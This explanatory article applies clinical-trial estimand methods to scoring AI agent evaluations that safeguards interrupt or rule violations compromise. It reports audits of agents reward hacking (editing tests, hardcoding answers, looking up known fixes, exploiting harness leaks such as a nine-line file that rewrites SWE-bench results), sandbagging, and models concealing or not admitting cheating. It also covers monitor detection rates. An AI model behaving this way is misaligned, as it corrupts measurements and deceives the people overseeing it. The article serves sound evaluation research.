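# How to score AI agents when safety interventions and rule violations interrupt their runs

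## What interrupts an agent's run, and how trial statisticians treat such events

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database, so that it can work through a task in many steps. Developers, government institutes and independent testers measure what agents can do by giving them sets of tasks and counting how often they succeed. The success rate is easy to interpret if the agent finishes every run and follows the rules. But often a filter blocks a command, a supervisor ends the session, the agent declines to continue, or it gets the right answer by copying it from a source it wasn't allowed to use. Evaluators then have to decide whether the run is a success, a failure or no evidence of either, and two evaluators who decide differently can publish different scores from the same logs.

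Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients in drug trials stop taking the drug, take a second one as well, or die before the final measurement. In 2019 an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers adopted a framework for stating exactly which question a trial answers when such events occur. Trial statisticians still argue over parts of it, but its main distinctions apply to agents with some adjustment.

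### How a run is set up and scored

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, describes the usual parts of an agent evaluation. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. A run is one attempt at a task (Anthropic calls this a "trial", which could be confused with a clinical trial). The harness is the software that passes instructions to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. When the run ends, one or more graders check it. A grader can be a set of software tests, another language model with a marking guide, or a person.

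Graders look at the transcript, which is the full record of the run, or at the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The two may not match. For example, an agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

Model outputs vary, so evaluators usually run each task several times and start each run from a clean copy of the environment. The most common score is the average over runs. Other scores measure whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) or whether all *k* do (pass^k). An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs succeeds three times out of three only about 42% of the time. All these scores require a verdict on every run, so a run without a clear verdict is a problem for each of them.

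### Events that complicate the score

A safeguard is any mechanism outside the agent, automatic or human, that can block, change or stop what the agent does. Each action it takes is a safety intervention. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes one such mechanism in *Tool Approval*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect. An approver, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, sees a tool call before it runs and makes one of five decisions: approve the call, modify its arguments, reject it, escalate it to the next approver, or terminate the run. An evaluator might let a short list of harmless commands through and send everything else to a human.

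When an approver rejects a tool call, the tool does not run, the model receives an explanation, and the run continues. The agent may find another route, or it may spend the rest of its budget on variants of the forbidden command. Either way, the grader can check the final state as usual, but its verdict now reflects both the agent and an outside correction. If the approver modifies the call instead, the verdict reflects more outside help, because the approver has done a little of the agent's work.

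Termination ends the run, often with the task half done. How it happens can depend on a technical setting. Some agents run their own tool loop and connect to Inspect through a bridge, and their runs end after three rejected responses in a row. An agent that persists until the third rejection is therefore logged as stopped, while one that makes the same first mistake but then changes course is logged as blocked.

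In a human takeover, a person does part of the task, such as repairing the configuration file or writing the reply to the customer. Even a perfect final state may then be little evidence of what the agent can do. The helper can also be another model. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes supervision by a more expensive, more powerful model as one form of review. A review that gives the agent no help can still affect the result by taking up time. Inspect's working-time limit excludes time spent waiting for approval or for a person to answer a question, as UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains. If an evaluator limits total elapsed time instead, a slow reviewer may cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

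The agent can also interrupt its own run by refusing the task or stopping to ask for guidance. Asking before deleting a customer's records is often right in real use, but in a benchmark with nobody to answer, the task stays undone and a grader that checks the final state will mark a failure.

Rule violations are actions that the task or its policy forbids, including exploiting a flaw in the test. Some violations make success possible. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic caught its model Claude reading the git history (the version-control record) left by earlier runs, which gave it an unfair advantage on some tasks. Sawarni and colleagues worked with ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark that forbids agents to edit the tests. If an agent rewrites a test until its program passes, the pass is not evidence of programming ability.

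Other violations do not help the agent. It may edit a test and still fail, or open a forbidden file, find nothing useful and then solve the problem properly. People can also disagree about whether an action is a violation. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, but Anthropic's engineers thought the solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

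### What rescue medication has to do with it

Trial statisticians take their vocabulary from the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually cited as E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH). The addendum defines an intercurrent event as one that occurs after treatment begins and affects how the measurements are interpreted or whether they exist. ICH does not regard such events as a defect of the trial. Patients stop taking drugs in ordinary practice too, and a trial that prevented them from doing so could lose its relevance to that practice.

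Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, explain the idea with a trial of dupilumab against placebo in patients with uncontrolled asthma. The outcome was FEV1, a measure of how forcefully a patient can breathe out, at week 12. Doctors could give a rescue treatment when a patient's asthma flared up, and patients on placebo might need it more often. A placebo patient who breathes easily at week 12 may owe that to the rescue treatment. If the analyst compares the week 12 measurements as they stand, the result describes the effect of dupilumab when rescue treatment is available. To estimate its effect without rescue treatment, the analyst needs to know what the rescued patients' FEV1 would have been if they had not been rescued, which nobody measured. Either effect is reasonable to estimate, and the two can differ a good deal.

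An estimand is the precisely defined quantity that a study is meant to estimate. The dupilumab trial shows how readers can misunderstand a result when researchers leave the estimand unstated. The investigators treated measurements after rescue or early stopping as missing, and their statistical model implicitly filled the gaps. The published number therefore estimated the effect of dupilumab if patients had kept taking it and had received no rescue treatment. But the investigators described their analysis as intention-to-treat, which many readers would take to mean that every patient's final result counted, whatever had happened in between. Only a reader who knew how the model worked could have figured out what the number estimated.

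Kahan and colleagues list five attributes that together fix an estimand:

- the population (patients with uncontrolled persistent asthma);
- the treatment conditions (dupilumab or placebo, each with standard care);
- the endpoint, meaning the outcome for each patient (FEV1 at week 12);
- the summary measure (the difference between the two means);
- the handling of each intercurrent event (as if patients continued the drug and had no rescue treatment).

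An agent evaluation has a counterpart to each: a set of tasks, an agent with its harness, a verdict on each run, an average, and a rule for runs that a safeguard interrupted or in which the agent cheated. Reporting only a success rate leaves that rule unstated.

ICH describes five strategies for handling such events. Kahan and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary patient who scores 3 at one month, then stops treatment, and scores 5 at the final measurement at two months.

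| Strategy | What it does | Value for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the outcome that occurred, whether or not the event happened | 5 |
| Composite | Builds the event into the outcome, usually as a failure or a poor score | 0, a value the investigators chose |
| Hypothetical | Targets the outcome that would have occurred had the event not happened | 9, which nobody observes and the analyst must estimate |
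| While on treatment | Uses only what the patient achieved before the event | 3 |
| Principal stratum | Restricts the question to patients who would not have the event under any of the treatments compared | None: the patient is outside the population |

ICH expects different strategies for different events within a study. It also lets investigators split an event by its reason, size or timing, so they can count stopping a drug because of side effects separately from stopping it because it does not work. An evaluator could likewise separate runs that a safeguard stopped because the agent was copying out private data from runs it stopped by false alarm, but only if someone recorded the reason for each stop.

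Kahan and colleagues also divide the common events by their effect on the outcome. A treatment-modifying event, such as rescue, changes what the patient receives, but the final outcome can still be measured. A truncating event, such as death, makes that measurement impossible. Blocked actions and takeovers resemble rescue. A stopped run is only partly like a death, because the environment remains and a grader can inspect how far the work got.

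Trial statisticians distinguish protocol deviations that change what an outcome means from those that don't, and the same distinction applies to an agent's rule violations. A patient who takes a prohibited drug has both broken the protocol and had an intercurrent event, because the drug alters the treatment. A missing consent form also breaks the protocol but usually doesn't change what the outcome means. Similarly, if a violation didn't influence an agent's result, the result still measures the agent's ability. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent succeeds within the rules still has to count the violation.

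### A crashed server is a different problem

If a cloud outage destroys the environment halfway through a run, the outcome is missing data, because the evaluator wanted an outcome and could have had one. ICH distinguishes missing data from intercurrent events with an example from cancer trials. A patient who switches to another treatment has had an intercurrent event, and the investigators must say how it bears on their question. If a patient has had no outcome event by the time the trial closes, the investigators have a missing data problem, which they address in the statistical analysis. Kahan and colleagues point out that a dead patient's week-12 measurement is not missing, because "missing" implies that someone could have collected it.

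Inspect makes a similar distinction. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer can return a verdict, raise an error, or mark a run as unscored because it could not reach a verdict. Runs with a verdict count in the denominator of the success rate. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a wrong answer should get a verdict, an execution failure should raise an error, and unscored runs are left out of the metrics.

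An evaluator's settings can move a run from one category to another. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that, by default, Inspect does not treat a content filter's refusal as an error and scores the run on whatever the agent produced. If the evaluator turns on a different option, the same refusal counts as an error, and errored runs normally receive no score, even though the agent did nothing differently. Crashes need similar care because an agent can cause one, for instance by filling its machine's memory. Inspect has an option to score crashed runs anyway, for evaluations in which a crash is itself a meaningful result. Similarly, ICH points out that a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may have left the trial because the drug was not working.

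Repeating runs that ended in an error is mostly neutral when the cause was a genuine outage. But UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results if certain inputs trigger the error, because those inputs get extra chances. For example, an invented agent might succeed in half its runs at a task, fail without crashing in a quarter, and crash the environment in the other quarter. If the evaluator repeats each crashed run once, the agent's success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5), only because crashing gives it a second attempt.

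### Estimands in machine-learning evaluation

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the ICH framework to machine learning. Their version of an estimand has four components: the scope or population the evaluation should cover, the strategy for acquiring and handling data, the metric, and the method of aggregation. Their main concern is rank reversal, where an evaluation ranks the worse of two models higher. In one demonstration, they predicted California house prices with a linear model and a decision tree. The tree was far more accurate, with a root mean squared error of about $74,000 against $200,000 for the linear model. Yet leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard procedure, ranked the linear model higher in 75% of 50,000 repetitions. The linear model made absurd predictions for a few unusual districts, and samples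 without those districts did not reveal this problem.

Binette and Reiter mention intercurrent events only once in their adaptation, among the topics ICH discusses, and define them in a footnote with medical examples. They adopt none of ICH's five strategies for handling them. This may be because their own examples are models that predict a price, group photographs of faces or format a reply, which leave little time for anything to intervene. An interrupted agent run would have to go under data handling, alongside missing labels and disagreements between annotators, which would merge intercurrent events with missing data, although ICH separates the two.

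One of Binette and Reiter's arguments does apply to interrupted agent runs. In their earlier project on patent records, annotators started from the system's output and corrected it, so the score measured how far that output was from a lightly corrected copy of itself. Binette and Reiter think the project should have declared that quantity as its estimand instead of only mentioning a possible bias. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who removes the stopped runs has estimated success among the runs that nobody stopped, and should describe the score that way.

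More recently, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) defined estimands for agent leaderboards by the mix of tasks, the source of the success labels and the treatment of cost. Huang compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and found a stable winner in only 5 of 45 pairs. The gaps between these entries are small enough that the scoring of a handful of runs could plausibly affect their ranking.

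### Where agent runs differ from patients

An ICH estimand describes a treatment effect, which compares patients' outcomes with what would have happened to the same patients under another treatment. A benchmark score is often a single agent's average, or a figure derived from such results, like the 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time). The ICH framework still applies, because ICH extends its principles to trials with only one arm. But a questionable rule for handling interruptions can distort a single average more than a comparison, because a shift that affects both averages equally doesn't change the difference between them. Even without interruptions, it is often unclear what a score is meant to estimate. NIST, the US standards institute, found that evaluators who average over questions may not make clear whether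 they mean accuracy on that benchmark or accuracy more generally.

When evaluators compare two agents, they can give both the same tasks, which balances difficulty without randomisation. They lose that balance if they drop different tasks for each agent. ICH has the same concern about trials in which investigators leave out some patients' measurements, which undoes part of what randomisation achieved.

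The other difference is that a safeguard can be either part of the system under test or an outside event that affects it. Medicine has a partial precedent. ICH notes that investigators can define a treatment as drug A added to background therapy B, "dosed as required", which makes a change in the dose of B part of the treatment. If they define the treatment as drug A alone, the same change is an intercurrent event. An evaluator can likewise choose what to score. A blocked command is part of the system's normal operation if the evaluator is scoring "this model with its approval filter", but it is an event that needs a strategy if the evaluator is scoring "this model". Huang treats the evaluated unit as a whole configuration, including tools, stopping rule and budget, and warns that a claim about the model alone needs a design that varies the other parts of the configuration.

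Sawarni and colleagues write *V*(π) for the expected outcome when a policy π decides when a reviewer steps in throughout a run, and π₀ for the policy of never intervening. A company that will deploy the agent with a reviewer wants *V*(π) for the policy it will use. A researcher who wants to know what the agent can do by itself wants *V*(π₀). The gain from reviewing is *V*(π) − *V*(π₀), which may be negative. Neither value is more correct than the other, and an evaluator can report both. Kahan and colleagues note that, in trials, using outcomes regardless of an event reflects routine practice only if the event would also occur in routine practice. This condition seems right for agents too, and a safeguard that exists only in the test laboratory fails it.

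An evaluator can also reset the environment and start again, whereas a doctor cannot return an asthma patient to week 0 and withhold the rescue drug. The evaluator can often repeat a task with the safeguard switched off, or let two agents attempt it many times and see how often each one triggers the safeguard. Sawarni and colleagues randomise within the run, so that each eligible tool call has a 50% chance of being checked by a reviewer. With these methods, evaluators can answer some questions that trial statisticians can approach only through assumptions.

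The advantage has limits. An agent's behavior varies between runs, so repeating a run does not show how the interrupted one would have ended. Resets can be incomplete, as with the leftover git history. Switching off a safeguard is acceptable only where the agent can do no real damage.

### Two agents to compare

In an invented example, two agents, A and B, each make 100 runs on the same tasks, with the same harness and safeguard. A clean run has no violation and no stop. In a stopped run, the safeguard ends the attempt before the agent finishes. There are no takeovers, refusals or crashes.

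| Result of the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 50 | 40 |
| Clean failure | 30 | 10 |
| Success with a violation | 8 | 25 |
| Failure with a violation | 2 | 5 |
| Stopped by the safeguard | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Agent A has more clean successes. Agent B has only a third as many clean failures as A, but it broke a rule in 30 of its completed runs, compared with 10 for A, and the safeguard stopped it twice as often. B might have been able to solve some of the tasks in its 25 rule-breaking successes without breaking a rule, and some of its 20 stopped runs might have ended well. The table doesn't show whether either is true, so it is unclear from the table alone which agent is better.

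## Deciding which runs count as rule-breaking

The comparison of agents A and B assumed that evaluators knew which successes involved a violation. In practice, they have to find violations by reading transcripts or having software read them, and they miss some violations and wrongly flag some clean runs. These mistakes affect any score that treats rule-breaking runs differently from clean ones. Even an evaluator who counts every success has to identify the violations to report how many successes involved one.

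### What evaluators mean by cheating

METR is a nonprofit that measures what frontier AI models can do, mostly on software tasks. When it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the cheating runs were scored. METR (2026) defined cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. This covers an agent that breaks a stated rule and one that exploits a loophole nobody had thought to forbid.

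The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, defines cheating entirely by what the evaluator wanted to measure. In the *Background* to its account of cheating, CAISI counts an unintended solution as a cheat whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that it was unwelcome, because the solution spoils the measurement either way. Such a solution also puts agents that keep to the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating more in terms of conduct, as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed in order to reach a goal by a shortcut. UK AISI does not take the label to imply an intention to deceive.

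Evaluators also differ on whether a failed attempt to cheat counts. CAISI's main figures cover only runs that succeeded because of cheating, while UK AISI counts attempts. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures. Suppose an agent working on SWE-bench Verified edits the tests but also repairs the bug properly. The edit has no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. CAISI would leave this run out of its count of successful cheats, but METR could mark it as a failure, depending on what its reviewers consider an attempt. It seems best to record separately whether the agent tried to cheat and whether the attempt helped, so that others can apply their own rule later.

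### How METR labels a run

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the path from raw runs to a published figure.

1. METR runs the agent six times on each task, which produces about 1,000 runs.
2. Language models read the transcripts and flag possible cheating, and a keyword search flags more.
3. Staff flag further runs by hand.
4. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and settle any changes to their scores. A run they judge to be cheating normally becomes a failure, even if it passed the task's automatic grader.
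5. The revised scores go into the statistical model that estimates the time horizon.

The runs should take about a day. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks because it also includes repairing broken infrastructure, doing the review and checking that the agent had a large enough token budget.

Reviewers check only the flagged runs, so a run that nobody flags keeps its original score, and the accuracy of the procedure depends on the flags. To measure that accuracy, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models. METR found natural examples of cheating through unusual scores, model-assisted classification and searches for words such as "exploit", "hack" and "fast path", and people reviewed each example before it was added. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts in total. METR presumed the other 8,229 to be harmless and expects about 6%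 of those labels, or some 490, to be wrong.

On the reviewed transcripts, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs when METR set them to raise false alarms on 5% of the good ones. These figures cover both reward hacking, the machine-learning term for this kind of cheating, and sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. They may be optimistic for new models because MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, and many of its other bad runs come from models that METR had instructed to misbehave, often in obvious ways.

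### Hidden tests, file checks and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on 154 hard problems from programming contests, giving the agent ten minutes per problem. The agent's folder contained the tests and the testing script, and the agent could read and change both. The researchers also hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The first method flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The second flagged changes to the test files, and the third used a language model to judge the finished program against the problem statement. A person then reviewed everything these methods flagged.

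Using hidden tests to detect rule-breaking produced errors in both directions. Of 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many test cases without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics, all from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed both the visible and hidden tests because the tests covered the problem poorly.

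The file check flagged five runs in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted the testing script, but each time the agent had already passed the tests and was apparently tidying up. In another run, Gemini edited the script before its last test, but its program also passed the original script. An evaluator who failed every run with an altered test file would have rejected six successes that did not depend on the alteration.

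Model judges did best. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. But this comparison included only 12 confirmed cases among 308 programs, and people only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large codebases. They note that in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the monitor missed 16.7% of the cheating runs and raised false alarms on 4.6% of the others, which is close to the MALT figures.

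Hidden tests can correct a score without anyone deciding whether the agent cheated. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

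That agent clearly cheated, but much of the gap could be due to bad engineering. Weaker models have larger gaps, and some programs fail because features that work separately do not share data properly. The cause hardly matters for the score, since a program that fails the hidden tests should fail either way. But an evaluator who used the gap to count violations would accuse many agents of cheating when they had only written poor code.

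CAISI uses model judges for a different job, searching old logs too numerous for people to read. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known cheats for that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports detections whose scores average at least 5. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to start with reviewers that flag too much and then reduce false alarms, because types of cheating that the tool never flags are harder to recover. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI showed them the intended solution.

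Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The models UK AISI tested did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. They also did not always mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. METR found that access to this reasoning made little difference to catching reward hacks, which usually leave traces in the code, but was important for catching sandbagging.

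### What audits have found

According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's June 2025 study of reward hacking found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks.

CAISI's audit, which NIST published in late 2025, covered past runs on SWE-bench Verified, on the hacking challenges of Cybench, and on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. People confirmed every successful cheat that CAISI reported. The percentages are lower bounds and pool models that behaved differently. For example, CAISI found that in 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified runs, the agent wrote code to satisfy the tests without fixing the bug. All of these runs came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which did this on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%.

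UK AISI's 2026 audit used a model to monitor runs on its own cybersecurity tasks and checked the monitor against cheats that people had found. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, and The Decoder reports how often. Also in 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repair tasks. Rogero (2026) reports the result in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

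| Audit | Runs examined | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | o3 on RE-Bench | Runs with reward hacking | 30.4% |
| METR, June 2025 | o3 on HCAST | Runs with reward hacking | 0.7% |
| CAISI | SWE-bench Verified | Runs that succeeded by looking up newer code | 0.1% |
| CAISI | Cybench | Runs that succeeded by finding answers online | 0.3% |
| CAISI | CVE-Bench (internal) | Runs that succeeded without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |
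| UK AISI | Five models on cybersecurity tasks | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | Successes that retrieved a known fix | 63% |

These rates aren't directly comparable because Cursor divided by successes, CAISI divided by all runs, and UK AISI counted attempts that may not have affected any score. (UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and know of no successful cheating that remains in the published results.) Still, 0.1% and 63% describe much the same behaviour, looking up an existing fix, and the different denominators cannot explain such a large gap. The newer model and the different benchmark probably explain more of it. An evaluator cannot apply a cheating rate from someone else's audit to a new agent.

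The evidence suggests that cheating inflates some agents' scores more than others. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, and UK AISI saw no clear trend with capability.

### Clear rules, ambiguous rules and leaked answers

An audit can establish that a success was illegitimate without settling whose fault it was. Sometimes the agent broke a clear rule, but in other cases the rule was ambiguous or missing, or the harness exposed the answer.

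CAISI's CVE-Bench runs show how much the count of rule-breaking runs depends on the wording of the task instructions. Some agents crashed the target server by flooding it with data instead of using the vulnerability described in the task. These runs account for the 4.8% in the table, the highest rate CAISI reported, but the instructions at the time did not state that agents had to use that vulnerability. CAISI has since added a rule that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. Its Cybench instructions similarly did not prohibit agents from looking up solutions online.

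Rules can also forbid too much. The old CVE-Bench instructions limited agents to the material provided, but CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. A reviewer who applied the instructions literally would have marked legitimate work as a violation. When CAISI rewrote its rules, its detection tool also raised fewer false alarms.

*EvilGenie* has a more extreme case. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for one input the grader accepts only (20250126, 1), although a huge number of other pairs are correct. An agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer from the test file. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in 44% of runs on nine such problems, compared with 0.7% on the rest. Nine problems is a very small sample, but Claude Code and Gemini CLI showed the same pattern.

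Clearer wording does not always stop the cheating. In METR's June 2025 study, whose figures Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs under the original instructions and in 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat." When METR asked it to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended, it cheated in 95% of runs, and none of the wordings METR tried brought the rate below 70%. A clear rule is still useful because without one, a violation could be explained as a misunderstanding of what was allowed.

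Faults in a benchmark's harness can let agents score without solving the task. CAISI once left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses and found 219 in ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of the ten, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. For SWE-bench, a nine-line file was enough, because the testing software loads it automatically and the file then rewrites every result as a pass. The study measured what agents could exploit, not how often they do. It also found that repeated rounds of attack and repair fixed many of the weaknesses in four benchmarks with sound basic designs, cutting the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%.

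CAISI is right that none of these successes is good evidence of the ability the task was meant to test, so none should be scored as an ordinary success. Scoring a run as a failure goes further, because it assumes the agent had a fair chance to succeed and didn't take it. That is reasonable when the agent broke a clear rule, since it could have made an honest attempt. It is also reasonable for some exploits that no rule mentions, such as rewriting the test results when asked to "fix this bug", which no sensible reading of the instruction allows.

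If a careful contractor could have read the instructions as permitting the shortcut, the evaluator should clarify them and run the task again. The evaluator should also fix and rerun the task if the agent came across the answer in ordinary work, such as reading a configuration file it needed. If repeating the runs is impossible, the evaluator can remove the faulty task for every agent, or publish the score both with those runs counted as violations and with them counted as legitimate. An agent that went looking for the answer after being told not to still broke the rules, even if the answer was exposed by mistake.

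Evaluators could excuse a model they favour by deciding after the fact that the rule it broke was unclear. This is a risk especially when a developer tests its own model. Reviewers can reduce it by judging the wording of each task without knowing which agent broke the rule.

### How labelling errors change the score

Suppose the evaluator has settled these questions and counts every run with a violation as a failure. Let *C* be the number of clean successes per 100 runs and *V* the number of successes with a violation. The detector wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean successes (the false-alarm rate) and correctly flags a share *d* of the violating ones (the detection rate). The measured score is then

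*C*(1 − *f*) + *V*(1 − *d*).

Errors in flagging failed runs do not appear in the formula, because a failed run scores zero whether or not it is flagged. They matter only if the evaluator also reports how often the agent broke the rules.

Agent A has 50 clean successes and 8 successes with a violation. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean runs and catches 80% of violations, Agent A keeps credit for 47.5 clean successes and gets undeserved credit for 1.6 others, for a score of 49.1. Agent B has 40 clean successes and 25 with a violation, so it scores 38 + 5 = 43.0. The table also gives scores for a weaker detector and for the case where human reviewers clear every false alarm.

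| Quality of the labels | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 5% false alarms, 80% detection | 49.1 | 43.0 |
| 5% false alarms, 40% detection | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| No false alarms, 80% detection | 51.6 | 45.0 |
| No false alarms, 40% detection | 54.8 | 55.0 |

When the detector catches 40% of rule-breaking runs, B scores higher than A, even though A has ten more clean successes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the agents tie at about 44% detection. The monitors METR tested do considerably better than that, so a reversal this large would require a detector that works poorly on a new model or a new kind of task.

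Human review of the flagged runs is still necessary, especially where cheating is rare. If 3 runs in 1,000 involve a cheat, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 50 clean runs along with two or three that involve cheating. But review of flagged runs can't catch the violations that nobody flagged, so B still comes out ahead in the last row of the table, even after the false alarms are cleared.

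The example also assumes that the detector works equally well on both agents. UK AISI found that the kinds of cheating vary widely between models, so that assumption may well be false. If the detector catches 80% of A's violations but less than about 56% of B's, B again ranks above A.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *T* is the number of successes before any are removed and *F* is the number of those that the detector flags, then

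*C* = (*dT* − *F*) / (*d* − *f*).

With 80% detection and 5% false alarms, 22 of B's 65 successes are flagged, and the formula gives (52 − 22) / 0.75 = 40, which is correct. But the result is correct only if the error rates are accurate. If the evaluator assumes 80% detection when the true figure is 40%, the corrected scores are 54.3 for A and 53.3 for B. A still leads, but by one point instead of ten.

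So evaluators need to measure detection on the agent they are testing by having people read some of the successes that nobody flagged. With 40% detection, B would have 53 unflagged successes, and 15 of them would contain a violation. A random sample of 20 would include five or six of those 15 on average, enough to warn evaluators before they publish a ranking.

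## Scoring what happened, with interventions and violations left in

The simplest way to score agents A and B is to accept the verdict on every run. Agent A succeeded in 58 of its 100 runs, 50 without a violation and 8 with one. Agent B succeeded in 65, 40 without a violation and 25 with one. Stopped runs count as failures because the agent didn't finish the task. B therefore leads by 65% to 58%.

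This is the treatment-policy strategy. An evaluator who uses it asks how often the task gets done when this agent works under this safeguard, whatever happens along the way. For *n* runs, the score is the mean of the observed outcomes,

(1/*n*) Σ *Y*ᵢ,

where *Y*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* passed and 0 if it did not. The score estimates *V*(π), the expected outcome when reviewers or filters follow the policy π that was in force during the test.

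### From intention-to-treat to agent scores

The strategy comes from the intention-to-treat principle in drug trials. According to FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of the ICH addendum, the principle requires analysts to include every relevant patient, keep each one in their randomly assigned group, and use the final measurements even of patients who stopped taking the drug. The result is the effect of prescribing a drug, which can differ from the effect of taking it.

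The strategy applies even when patients take treatment that the protocol forbids. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* describes a pain trial in which the analyst keeps the pain scores of patients who took prohibited painkillers. An evaluator might similarly accept an agent's success even though it broke the rules.

Fang and Jin (2025), in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, describe how an analyst ignores an event in the data. If a patient switches to rescue medication at month 4, the analyst changes the treatment record to show the patient staying on the original drug, and leaves the outcome alone. The equivalent for an agent would be to relabel every command a reviewer corrected, and every step a person took over, as the agent's own work.

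Trial researchers often use this strategy without declaring it. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* determined how researchers had handled intercurrent events in 125 trials, and 96 of these (77%) used treatment policy throughout. Only four of the 125 stated any strategy. Evaluators of agents can make the same choice by default, because a harness that averages its graders' verdicts produces a treatment-policy score unless someone changes the verdicts first.

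### Runs that continue and runs that stop

The strategy needs an outcome that still exists after the event. The FDA therefore rules it out for events such as death, and Fang and Jin use the composite strategy for those. Blocked commands don't cause this problem, because the run continues to its normal end.

How to score a stopped run is less clear. If the evaluator scores it as "task not completed", it gets a zero, as it would under the composite strategy, which counts the stop itself as a failure. The choice between the two strategies then doesn't affect the scores of agent A's 10 stopped runs or agent B's 20.

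But if the evaluator grades the state a run leaves behind, some stopped runs will pass. An agent may have finished a repair and been deleting temporary files when the safeguard ended the session. Or it may have been trying to issue a refund that a customer demanded but the airline's policy forbids. Because the safeguard stopped the run before the refund went through, the database is still correct, and a grader that checks only the database will record a success. Evaluators should decide before the test which of these scoring rules to use.

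The two strategies also give different results when an agent succeeds but commits a violation, or succeeds after a block. Suppose the safeguard had also rejected one command in each of ten of A's clean successes. A's treatment-policy score would still be 58%, but a composite score that treated every block as a failure would no longer count those ten runs as successes.

### Safe and unsafe success in customer service

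*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies how a safeguard changes the results of customer-service agents. It uses τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and edits an airline's or shop's database. A run passes if the final database matches the expected one, so the benchmark's ordinary success rate is a treatment-policy score.

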